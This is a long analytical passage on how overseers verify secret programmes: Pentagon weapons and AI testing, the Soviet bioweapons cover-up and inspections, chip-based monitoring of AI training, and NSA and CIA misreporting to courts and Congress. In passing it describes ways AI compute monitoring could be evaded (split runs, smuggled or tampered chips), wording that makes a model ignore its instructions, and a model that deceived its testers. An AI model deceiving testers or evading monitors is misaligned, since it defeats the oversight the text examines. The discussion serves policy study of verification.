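The Pentagon's argument has some merit, because testing takes time and people can also die because a weapon arrives late. The armed services have their own test agencies, so some of the work overlaps. But the Sergeant York shows why Congress wanted the overlap, since the Army's agencies had all the data and the Army still reached the more convenient conclusion. Before adjusting for inflation, six years of the promised savings would about equal what the Pentagon spent on that gun.

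The order left the director's legal duties in place, because only Congress can change them. The office must still approve test plans and report before full production, with about as many people as it had in 1988, when weapons depended far less on software. Any harm from the cuts will be hard to measure, because a flaw that evaluators miss may not show up until troops have used the weapon for years.

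### Testing military AI

The Pentagon tests some military AI much as it tests other weapons. Its policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, calls for realistic testing and for senior officials to review most new designs. In December 2024 the testing office issued a manual on evaluating systems that use AI, and about six months later it lost half its staff.

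Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are tested less consistently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a memo by a policy fellow, says the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable safety tests for AI, especially for systems with open-ended uses. The main effort it describes is a pilot scheme, begun in February 2024, in which the company Scale AI helps develop tests for models intended for military use. The memo argues for stricter testing, so its author had reason to emphasise the gaps.

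It also mentions that Scale AI is building AI tools for the American military commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The company therefore both supplies military AI and designs the tests for it. Congress set up the testing office to keep those roles separate. The memo recommends that the Pentagon take over testing from the companies, but would give much of the work to the Pentagon's main AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office. That office supplies AI to the armed forces, so its position would be similar to the Army's when the Army evaluated its own gun.

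The memo makes a stronger case for testing people and AI together. In an American programme developing AI to fly fighter aircraft in combat, expert pilots could override the system, and they often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A test of the software alone would have missed this. In other jobs, too much trust could be just as serious a problem.

Even with independent testers, the arrangements that Congress made for guns and aircraft would suit AI badly, partly because they depend on a design staying the same long enough to test. Nearly 20 weeks passed between the start of the Sergeant York's operational test and the final decision. A model updated weekly would have changed nearly 20 times in that period, and the verdict would describe a version no longer in use. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to make new commercial models available to its staff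 within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for a full operational test.

An AI programme also has no production line to stop. Most of the cost of a gun programme comes after the decision to produce in quantity, so Congress placed its check there. But once a model is running on a military network, giving it to another 100,000 people takes little more than computing power. The director's legal powers also apply mainly to programmes above a spending threshold. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, which is below the threshold. The director can add smaller programmes to the list, but has fewer people to examine them.

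A check better suited to software would apply to each significant update and each new use. The memo proposes testing models throughout their working lives, though it notes there is no agreement on how often. To be 95% confident that a model fails at a task less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With ten tasks and weekly updates, that comes to about 156,000 trials a year. Computers could run that many if the tasks were simple to score, but it is too many for realistic exercises with soldiers, which would have to be kept for the biggest changes and the most dangerous uses.

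A system with many uses is also harder to evaluate. The Sergeant York had one main job, and even then the Army's evaluators could not agree on how to measure success. A single language model might summarise intelligence reports, plan supply convoys and suggest targets. Good summaries would be little evidence that it could suggest targets well, and a commander may find a use that nobody tested. An overall rating of "effective" would therefore mean very little unless it named the task.

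Secrecy already limits what the public learns from weapons tests. GAO reported in 1986 that the Sergeant York had trouble identifying some incoming objects, but the details were classified. In recent years the testing office has also left parts of its annual report out of the public version. The reasons for secrecy can be stronger with AI. If testers discover that certain wording in a document makes a model ignore its instructions, an enemy who reads their report can use the same wording immediately.

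Congress could receive those findings in secret while the public got a general statement about whether the model was fit for each use. But a government that wanted to impress a rival with its military AI would have a reason to classify even that statement. Members of Congress without access to the secret report would then hear only the government's boasts about its AI.

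## The hidden Soviet biological weapons programme and inspection between states

In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the US Army planned to make a weapon look better to Moscow than it was. The Soviet Union, by contrast, hid its biological weapons programme from Washington. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It then built by far the world's largest germ-weapons programme and denied its existence for nearly two decades.

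The Biological Weapons Convention made the Soviet programme easy to hide. It provided for no inspections, and it permits research on vaccines and other defences, which uses many of the same germs and much of the same equipment as weapons research.

### Biopreparat and its cover

President Nixon ended the American germ-weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Soviet leaders decided to start a modern one that would use genetic engineering. The official documents are still secret, so Zilinskas relies mainly on scientists who worked in the programme's civilian half. They say the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Politburo, persuaded the leaders. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West's, and military money was the quickest way to catch up. In a possibly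 apocryphal remark, Ovchinnikov said the party would refuse to fund ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Chen Jin also won money for his research by promising what the state wanted.

In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, which outsiders took for a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the health and agriculture ministries. The armed forces ran five more sites. Officials prepared "legends", or harmless explanations, for what visitors might see. The programme was also compartmentalised, so even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made decisions about the weapons.

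Scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them the United States was still developing germ weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the American programme had ended. A scientist who believed the briefings would have had little reason to object to breaking a treaty that the United States was apparently also breaking.

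The Soviet government hid the biological weapons it had promised not to have, but it also exaggerated its chemical weapons, which no treaty then banned it from owning. This deception led American officials to overestimate the threat from chemical weapons, which Soviet planners considered secondary.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), and killed at least 66 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) cites people from the programme who said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent. The authorities blamed the deaths on meat from infected animals. They put up posters about uninspected meat, burned any they found at road checkpoints, and vaccinated tens of thousands of people. The KGB confiscated the hospital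 records.

Rumours reached the West through an émigré newspaper that October. American analysts went back to their satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. The CIA soon concluded that the laboratory had probably released the spores, and asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review the evidence. He was sceptical because most of the reports were second-hand and the same agencies had accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain", a charge that was later discredited.

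In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and presented autopsy data to support the claim that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Their count of 64 deaths was nearly accurate, but their explanation was false. Soviet experts in Vienna had similarly combined genuine measurements with a misleading explanation of the Chernobyl accident. Meselson called the doctors' account plausible, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. Although he was an independent scientist, he relied on evidence that Soviet officials had selected.

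He kept asking to visit the city, and after the Soviet Union collapsed he got permission. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues worked out the source without the confiscated records, using gravestones, autopsy notes, a list of victims whose families were due compensation, and interviews with relatives (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994).

The researchers first mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, and those classes began on Monday 2 April. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres from the laboratory. The researchers then used weather records to date the release.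 Between the first reserve class and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along that line only on 2 April, and it seldom did so during the rest of the month.

Contaminated meat could hardly have produced that pattern, so the study established where the anthrax came from, but not what Compound 19 was for. Meselson estimated that no more than a gram was released, an amount that a laboratory testing vaccines might hold. American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. The best evidence that the site made weapons came from insiders such as Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, who said that it produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

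Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, became Russia's president in 1991. In 1992 he said that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible for the leak, and he told President Bush that Russian experts were still deceiving both of them. But in 1998 a senior general at the Russian defence ministry dismissed the story of the leak, and Zilinskas writes that high-level officials under Vladimir Putin have called the whole programme defensive.

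### The defectors and the visits

By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had collected substantial intelligence about the programme, but it took a defector to make their leaders act. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, escaped to Britain in 1989. Bush and Margaret Thatcher then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited a joint team to visit Biopreparat. Alibek's account, after he defected in 1992, showed that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the programme.

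David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The team visited four institutes in January 1991, after long negotiations about access and vaccinations that gave the hosts time to clean up. At Obolensk, officials used quarantine rules as an excuse to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technicians said they were studying smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts claimed sealed milling machines, which can grind dried germs into a fine powder, were for salt. The team had chosen these sites because Pasechnik knew them well, which probably made the false explanations easier to detect.

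A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. It found decaying bunkers and derelict bomb-filling equipment from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a programme in reserve.

In September 1992 the three governments set terms for the visits in a joint statement, whose text the Federation of American Scientists has published. Russia said in the statement that it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biology programmes. Visitors could enter any non-military site, take samples, talk to staff and make recordings, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The governments left military sites to a working group.

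British and American experts visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994. They had to give only 24 hours' notice, but the Russians limited what they saw by using legal ownership to define a "site". Two of the factories shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and the Russians offered to show those neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up another visit. The experts still found aerosol test chambers, production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons at three of the sites, which were evidence of work after the treaty took effect in 1975.

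Russian experts then inspected two Pfizer sites and a government laboratory in the United States, and a vaccine company in Liverpool. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed any company, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry.

The process broke down over military sites, which Russia would not open. In 1994 its negotiators also insisted on rules that limited each visit to two days. Britain and the United States described their own past programmes in confidence. Russia eventually gave a similar briefing, but it fell far short of what they expected. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart, who never replied. Kelly blames a general lack of resolve as well as Russian obstruction. Because the armed forces had run much of the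 programme, visits that left out their laboratories could not have shown that it had ended. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still describes considerable uncertainty about whether Russia dismantled the programme it inherited.

Negotiators spent the late 1990s on a protocol that would have added verification to the convention, but the effort collapsed in 2001. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, describes how the American delegation tried to end the negotiating group's mandate less than two hours before a conference was due to close. The main substitute has been an annual declaration about biological research, which states are politically but not legally bound to make. Diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left some secret biodefence work out of its declarations. The claim is anonymous but plausible, since a government that considered the work lawful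 might still have thought it too sensitive to declare.

### Why states refuse inspectors

A state that is obeying a treaty can have good reasons to keep inspectors out, so Russia's refusal to open its military laboratories is not by itself proof of guilt. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government to attack or to spot other weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

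Their model has one state that could secretly arm and another that watches it. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, k its cost, and G the gain from success compared with being punished. S is the value the two states save by keeping the agreement, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. τ is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the agreement deters cheating if

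[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The state loses the reward either when the new weapon appears or when monitors catch the attempt before then.

If S = 20, G = 100, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, monitors need at least a 39% chance of noticing cheating. If cheating can succeed twice as fast, so that λ = 0.2, they need at least 94%. Now suppose that any inspection with more than a 60% chance of noticing cheating would reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack. An agreement is then possible in the first case, using inspections with a 39% to 60% chance of noticing cheating, but not in the second.

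Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. In their account, Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. The obstruction made other governments suspect that he still had weapons, and it contributed to the 2003 invasion. Iraq had also hidden real weapons work for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

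Iraq after 1996 and Russia in 1994 therefore behaved alike, although Iraq had largely stopped and Russia still had much to hide, so the other side can learn little from a refusal alone. The theory also explains the trouble over Pfizer, where the secrets were trade secrets rather than military ones.

Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that everyone immediately learns when a state has acquired the new weapon, which fits the Soviet case badly. The Soviet Union had germ weapons for years without the West being sure of it, and a state could keep a powerful AI model secret in the same way. If a state can hide its success, monitors have to be better than the formula suggests.

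States sometimes accept intrusive inspection. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors verify a ban on medium-range missiles, because by then they thought the risk to their other secrets was fairly small. Upheaval at home can also make states more willing to accept inspection, Vaynman argues in a new book described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. The collapse of the Soviet Union opened laboratories that no outsider could have entered ten years earlier.

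### Chips that report their own use

No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI development. Most of the detailed proposals start with computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sketches an agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI.

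*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how chips could do much of the reporting. In a simple version, a protected meter on each chip counts the calculations the chip performs. The chip signs the total with a secret key stored in its hardware, so an inspector can check that nobody has altered the number. The inspector then adds up the totals and compares the sum with what the state has declared. Further mechanisms could show which chips are connected to one another, or stop a chip working unless it holds a current licence.

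Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a computer at a known location could also help to prove where the chip is. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second of the signal being sent, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres from the computer.

A limit on training runs could be set at 10²⁶ operations, the level at which an American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report them. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of that size would take one chip about 2.9 million days, or 29,000 chips 100 days. Meters would easily detect such a run on registered chips.

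Chip inspections would miss smuggled chips, older chips without a meter, and anything in a military data centre that the state had not declared. A developer could also divide a training run among many groups of chips, each too small for inspectors to monitor. And a state that owns the chips has plenty of time to open them and tamper with them, which is harder to prevent than ordinary hacking.

Even honest reports would show rivals how much computing power a state has and, if they included locations, where to attack. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a possible future in which states hold back one another's AI by threatening sabotage. A register of data centres would be very useful for making such threats. O'Gara and colleagues hope that cryptography can confirm a claim about a training run without revealing the data or the model, but they list privacy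 and tampering among the unsolved problems.

The technology is immature. O'Gara and colleagues based their paper on an August 2024 workshop that mostly produced research questions. Barnett wrote in 2026 that monitoring still had to progress beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and would have to withstand attacks by states. He suggests that two governments that distrusted the meters could instead disconnect their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. Disconnection is much easier to check, but it would end any useful work on those chips.

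### Interviews and resident inspectors

People can tell inspectors things that no meter would record. Barnett suggests that inspectors keep track of leading AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. An interviewer might hear about an undeclared project, a safety test that went badly, or a colleague who had stopped publishing and moved to a military site. Relatively few people can advance the most capable systems, so Barnett thinks it might be hard to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

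The Soviet visits are a mixed precedent for interviewing staff. The technicians at Koltsovo told the truth about smallpox, but they were still working under superiors who contradicted them. Pasechnik and Alibek told their full stories only after leaving the country. Compartmentalisation would also limit what an honest researcher could say, and someone who had heard only a cover story would repeat it sincerely. As AI systems take over more of the research, there may be fewer people to interview.

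Interviews could also reveal too much. A researcher who explains why a project needs so many chips may give away a valuable training method, and a list of leading scientists would help a foreign intelligence service recruit them. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors may be spies. Interviews need no new technology, and weapons inspectors have long used them, but governments have not used them to inspect one another's AI laboratories.

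A resident inspector works at a site permanently, which makes it much harder for staff to remove evidence before a visit. Barnett takes his model from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at American nuclear power plants. At a data centre, resident inspectors could count chips, check seals and cameras, and notice new cables or machines. The missile treaty of 1987 is an international precedent. Under it, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They mainly checked what left the gates, which protected most of the secrets inside.

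That compromise would work badly for AI, because a model can be sent out over a cable. To know what the chips were doing, inspectors would need to see the software or rely on meters, and either could expose the developer's methods. They would learn the building's layout and security routines in any case, but nothing about a second data centre elsewhere. Russia's narrow definition of a site in 1993 shows how a host can use that limit. Resident inspection is well established in the nuclear industry, but so far it has only been proposed for checking a rival's AI.

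### Watching from outside

Analysts can gather intelligence without another state's permission by looking for data centres in satellite images, studying electricity supplies and tracking chip sales. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example would need roughly 40 megawatts, including cooling, which is as much as tens of thousands of homes use. A new building that used that much power would be difficult to hide from a determined intelligence service.

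These methods are the most mature of the four, and they do not require the observed state to admit inspectors. They have helped make agreements possible before. Coe and Vaynman note that between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft.

However, a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Chips at an existing military base might not stand out. Intelligence can also be hard to use, because publishing it may expose the source, while everyone else has to take the accusation on trust if it stays secret. Before Pasechnik defected, Western governments had years of evidence about germ weapons but could not make an accusation that Moscow had to answer.

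### Buildings, copies and better methods

Large-scale AI training is easier to spot than biological weapons work was, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Biopreparat's factories could pass for ordinary drug plants, and a small laboratory was enough for dangerous research.

The advantage mostly disappears once a model exists. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a handful can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Barnett thinks nobody yet knows how to prove that a state has deleted every copy, partly because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Germs pose a similar problem because a laboratory can regrow a destroyed stockpile from one vial.

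Past biological weapons work left physical traces. Visitors in 1993 could still recognise test chambers and hardened production lines, and the deaths at Sverdlovsk followed the path of the wind. A data centre, by contrast, looks the same before and after a banned training run, and an unreleased model has no victims whose cases outsiders could investigate.

Better training methods weaken inspection further, because developers then need fewer chips to reach the same ability. Estimates cited by Barnett put the yearly fall in the computing required at anywhere from 3 to 60 times. If a developer starts with 29,000 chips and trains for 100 days, it would later need roughly the following number for an equally capable model:

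| Yearly fall in computing needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9,700 chips | 3,200 chips |
| 10 times | 2,900 chips | 290 chips |
| 60 times | 480 chips | 8 chips |

The highest estimate may well be too high, and progress could slow. But even at the lowest estimate, work that needs a large data centre today would need only a modest one in two years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit and monitoring smaller groups of chips, which would mean more inspections and expose more secrets. Barnett's agreement would also restrict research into better methods, but inspectors would find that hard to enforce because a small team can do such research in an ordinary office. To show that it had no secret research programme, a state might have to open the kind of military site that Russia kept closed.

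Counting chips also reveals little about what a model can do. A government could declare every chip accurately and still understate its system's ability to break into computer networks, or hide that the system had deceived its testers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that secure hardware might let outsiders test a model without seeing its weights. A rival's inspectors would then learn directly what the model can do, including the abilities a state would most want to keep secret. In the race model described earlier, that knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

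## The NSA phone-records programme and reporting from inside secret work

A state that will not show its secrets to a rival's inspectors can still show them to its own judges and legislators. In the United States, a secret court supervised the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records from 2006. For more than two years the government gave that court a false description of how the agency searched the records. The judges could not examine the system themselves, and the officials who described it to them did not fully understand it. There is no good evidence that anyone set out to deceive the court.

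### What the court allowed

The NSA began collecting the phone records after the attacks of 11 September 2001, on the president's authority alone. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, the government first obtained court approval on 24 May 2006 and had to renew it about every 90 days. The approval came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to rule on requests to spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. Its members are ordinary federal judges who serve part-time, and in 2006 they normally heard only the government's side.

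Phone companies sent the NSA a daily copy of their call records, which showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Almost all the records were of people who were not suspected of anything. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse the government's request for the records. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), which he issued on 2 March, is the main public account of what went wrong.

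The court had agreed to the programme because officials swore it was vital for tracking terrorists and proposed strict limits on searching the records. Analysts could look up a phone number only if they had "reasonable, articulable suspicion", meaning specific facts that connected the number to a terrorist group the court had named.

### The alert list

The NSA kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Each day its software compared the list with new call records and notified analysts of any matches. In August 2006 the government told the court that the list held 3,980 numbers, and that each had either met the standard or was directly linked to a number that had. The government gave much the same description in every later report up to December 2008.

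In fact, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009, or about 11%, had met the standard. The software compared the other 15,900 with Americans' call records every day, which the court had forbidden. Analysts still needed an approved number to trace a match any further through the records, which limited the breach. But the limits on searching were one of the court's two reasons for allowing the programme.

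Justice Department lawyers discussed the alert list with NSA staff at a briefing on 9 January 2009, according to a memorandum the U.S. government (2009) filed with the court. Six days later the department reported the problem to the judges. The NSA shut the list down on 24 January, according to a report the U.S. government (2013) later declassified. The briefing probably exposed the error because it brought together people who knew the court's rules and people who knew how the list worked.

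Over five days in April 2008, 31 NSA analysts searched the phone records with 2,373 unapproved numbers without realising which database they were using. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst never installed the new version, and two others used 280 unapproved numbers after the NSA had fully introduced the change. In February 2009 the agency discovered that a second automated tool had been searching with unapproved numbers since May 2006. The Department of Justice informed the court on 26 February in its *Notice of Compliance Incidents* (2009).

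### How the NSA explained it

The NSA told the court that some of its staff had thought the limits applied only to "archived" records, those already stored in certain databases. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to archive a record, so under that interpretation it could have ignored the limits whenever it wanted.

An NSA lawyer drafted the false description in August 2006 and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was true. Those who knew better did not correct it. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, said the reviewers had understood the terms differently and had not noticed. He added that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

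The office of James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, gave a similar explanation when it released the documents in 2013. In a statement quoted by the blog emptywheel, the office blamed complicated technology and a lack of shared understanding for what it called unintentional misrepresentations.

Both explanations come from officials who would rather admit to confusion than dishonesty. Still, the lawyer's request to his colleagues is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive, and the NSA went on to report further violations that the court might never have discovered. More damagingly, the agency's lawyers had allowed unapproved numbers on the alert list because the NSA did the same with data it collected under other powers. Walton suspected that the agency had treated the data collected under the court's orders like everything else it held.

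The earlier incentive model fits this case poorly because it assumes that the official knows the fact being hidden. The people who wrote this report believed it, so a heavier penalty for lying would not have changed it, except perhaps by making them check more carefully.

### Why cleared overseers depend on the people they oversee

Walton wrote that the court had to "rely heavily on the government" to monitor the programme, and that he no longer had the necessary confidence in the government. At a hearing in August 2006, another judge had asked an NSA witness to affirm that the first report was accurate. The witness did, but an oath gives little protection against a sincere mistake.

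A small independent check would have worked much better. If a technician working for the court had picked two numbers at random from the alert list in January 2009 and asked to see the approval for each, the technician would almost certainly have found a violation, because the chance that both had been approved was about 1% (0.11 × 0.11). The judges had the clearances and the legal authority to ask. But they had no technical staff looking at the system, and the reports gave them no reason to think the list needed checking.

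Members of Congress may know about a secret programme and still be unable to correct a false public statement about it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, then added "not wittingly". Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew about the phone records, but he could not contradict Clapper publicly without revealing classified information. The public learned about the collection three months later from leaked documents, and Clapper apologised for his answer, which he called "clearly erroneous".

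An AI programme's overseers could depend even more on its staff, because even a model's developers cannot read its weights line by line, as an outsider can check a list of phone numbers. For example, an agency might tell a committee that its model never sends a message outside a secret network without human approval. This could be false if the official who wrote the briefing knew only how the main office had set up the model, and a team elsewhere ran it with fewer restrictions. To catch the error, the committee would need its own technical staff and permission to inspect the settings on each system.

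### The Senate's study of CIA interrogations

The Senate Intelligence Committee judged the CIA more harshly than Walton judged the NSA. After the 2001 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used waterboarding, long periods without sleep and other brutal methods on some of them. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of its study of the programme. The study had taken more than five years and drawn on over six million pages of documents.

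The committee found that the CIA had repeatedly given the White House, the Justice Department and Congress inaccurate information about how it treated prisoners and whether its methods worked. Its staff examined the 20 successes the CIA had cited most often and concluded that the CIA's account of each was wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases the prisoner had given the information before the harsh treatment began, and in others the CIA already had it from another source. The CIA had also said it held fewer than 100 prisoners, but the committee counted at least 119.

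In its reply, the CIA admitted serious mistakes and some inaccurate statements, but denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled anyone. It maintained that the interrogations had produced intelligence that helped prevent attacks. John Brennan, its director at the time, said nobody could know whether the harsh methods had led prisoners to provide useful information. The CIA also objected that the committee's staff had not interviewed the officers involved. The committee answered that a criminal investigation had prevented interviews and that it had used transcripts of earlier ones.

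The CIA's objection is partly valid for questions of intent, because documents often leave it unclear what an official believed. It matters much less for the order of events. If a cable shows that a prisoner named someone on Monday and the harsh treatment began on Tuesday, the treatment could not have produced the name, whatever people say in interviews.

The committee had received misleading briefings for years, and learned more once it could read the original cables. Even then, its staff had to work in a building provided by the CIA, on a computer network the CIA had set up. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched files in the committee's section of the network, and Brennan apologised.

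### Repairs to the NSA's programme

In March 2009 Walton let the NSA go on collecting phone records but required it to get the court's permission for each search unless a life was in imminent danger. He also required evidence that any technical fix had been tested successfully, because earlier fixes had failed. In a separate case, the NSA had found that a filter meant to prevent excess collection at one site had not worked since the site opened six months earlier.

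Staff found the second tool during a review of the whole system that the NSA's director had ordered. The agency also appointed a director of compliance in 2009, and by 2013 it had about 300 compliance staff, roughly four times as many as before. The court let the NSA approve its own searches again in September 2009. But that November, Walton still considered the agency's reports too vague to settle his concerns about Americans' privacy, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

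Walton also asked the government to justify the programme's value. It had cited 275 reports to the FBI, which had led to three preliminary investigations, and he was not impressed. In 2013 officials said NSA surveillance had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots, but most of these involved other programmes. PBS reported that the government could point to only one terrorism case that came to light solely through the phone records, that of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali group. So officials had misinformed overseers about how the NSA searched the records and had probably exaggerated what the searches achieved.

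The public knew none of this until Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, leaked documents in June 2013. The government declassified Walton's order that September. In 2015 Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could ask them for specific ones. The law also requires the government to review the court's important opinions for release.

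The 2015 law also created a panel of outside advisers, who hold clearances and can argue against the government. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. Advisers can be lawyers or experts in communications technology. Had the panel existed in 2006, its advisers would probably still have missed the alert list, because nothing in the government's description suggested a new legal question.

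### Did errors fall?

There is no consistent public count of the NSA's errors before and after 2009. The available evidence is mixed:

- In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the government had misdescribed how the NSA collected internet messages. He wrote that it was the third substantial misrepresentation about a major programme in less than three years.
- An internal NSA audit, which Snowden leaked, counted 2,776 violations of privacy rules in the year to March 2012, across many programmes. Most were unintentional. More compliance staff will find more violations, so the total does not show whether the agency was becoming more or less careful.
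- In 2018 the NSA deleted all the call records it had gathered under the 2015 law, because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to receive and it could not separate them from the rest. It abandoned the programme early the next year.

The NSA announced the 2018 deletion itself, which suggests that it had become better at reporting errors, though there is weaker evidence that it had become much better at avoiding them.

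The court also remained easy to mislead. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's election campaign. The judges had approved all four. The inspector general could compare the applications with the FBI's files, which the judges had not seen.

### Whom an insider may tell

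Engineers who knew how the alert list worked could have corrected the court's mistake if they had known what the court believed. Some NSA officials objected to the phone-records programme in 2009. PBS reports that they proposed leaving the records with the phone companies and quickly requesting the relevant ones, much as Congress required six years later. The NSA was still collecting records in bulk when Snowden leaked the documents.

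An official who gives classified information to a reporter risks prosecution, even if the information reveals a crime. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civil servants but excludes those at the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies. Separate rules forbid their superiors from punishing them for reporting wrongdoing to an inspector general or, through the proper channels, to Congress. Revoking a security clearance counts as punishment under these rules, which matters because people in secret work cannot do their jobs without one. But employees who are punished must generally pursue their complaints inside the executive branch and cannot take them to an ordinary court.

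A 1998 law created the route for reporting an "urgent concern" to Congress. The term covers serious abuses, violations of law and major failures in intelligence work. It also covers making a false statement to Congress or deliberately withholding an important fact from it. An analyst who knew that an intelligence agency had shown a committee fake test results for an AI model would therefore have a strong case for using this route.

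The law excludes disagreements about public policy. That could be a problem for someone who reports that a model is too dangerous to use, because the agency might reply that it has considered the danger and accepts it. The complaint would be stronger if it alleged that the agency had hidden test results from the people who decided to use the model.

### The 2019 complaint

The best-known use of the urgent-concern route began on 12 August 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election.

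| Step | Time the law allows | What happened in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector general for the intelligence agencies assesses the complaint and sends it to the Director of National Intelligence | 14 days | Michael Atkinson found it credible and urgent, and sent it on 26 August |
| The director passes it to the House and Senate intelligence committees | 7 days | Due on 2 September, but the committees received it on 25 September |

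Joseph Maguire, the acting director, consulted the White House and the Justice Department before deciding how to handle the complaint. The department's lawyers concluded that it was not an urgent concern because the president's phone call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Atkinson disagreed, and on 9 September he told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The committees demanded to see it, and the House opened an impeachment inquiry the day before they received it.

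The complaint also alleged that White House staff had moved the record of the call to a computer system meant for especially sensitive secrets. The White House confirmed that the record was there, but officials disputed that this was a cover-up. A system designed to protect intelligence could keep an embarrassing document from people who would normally have seen it.

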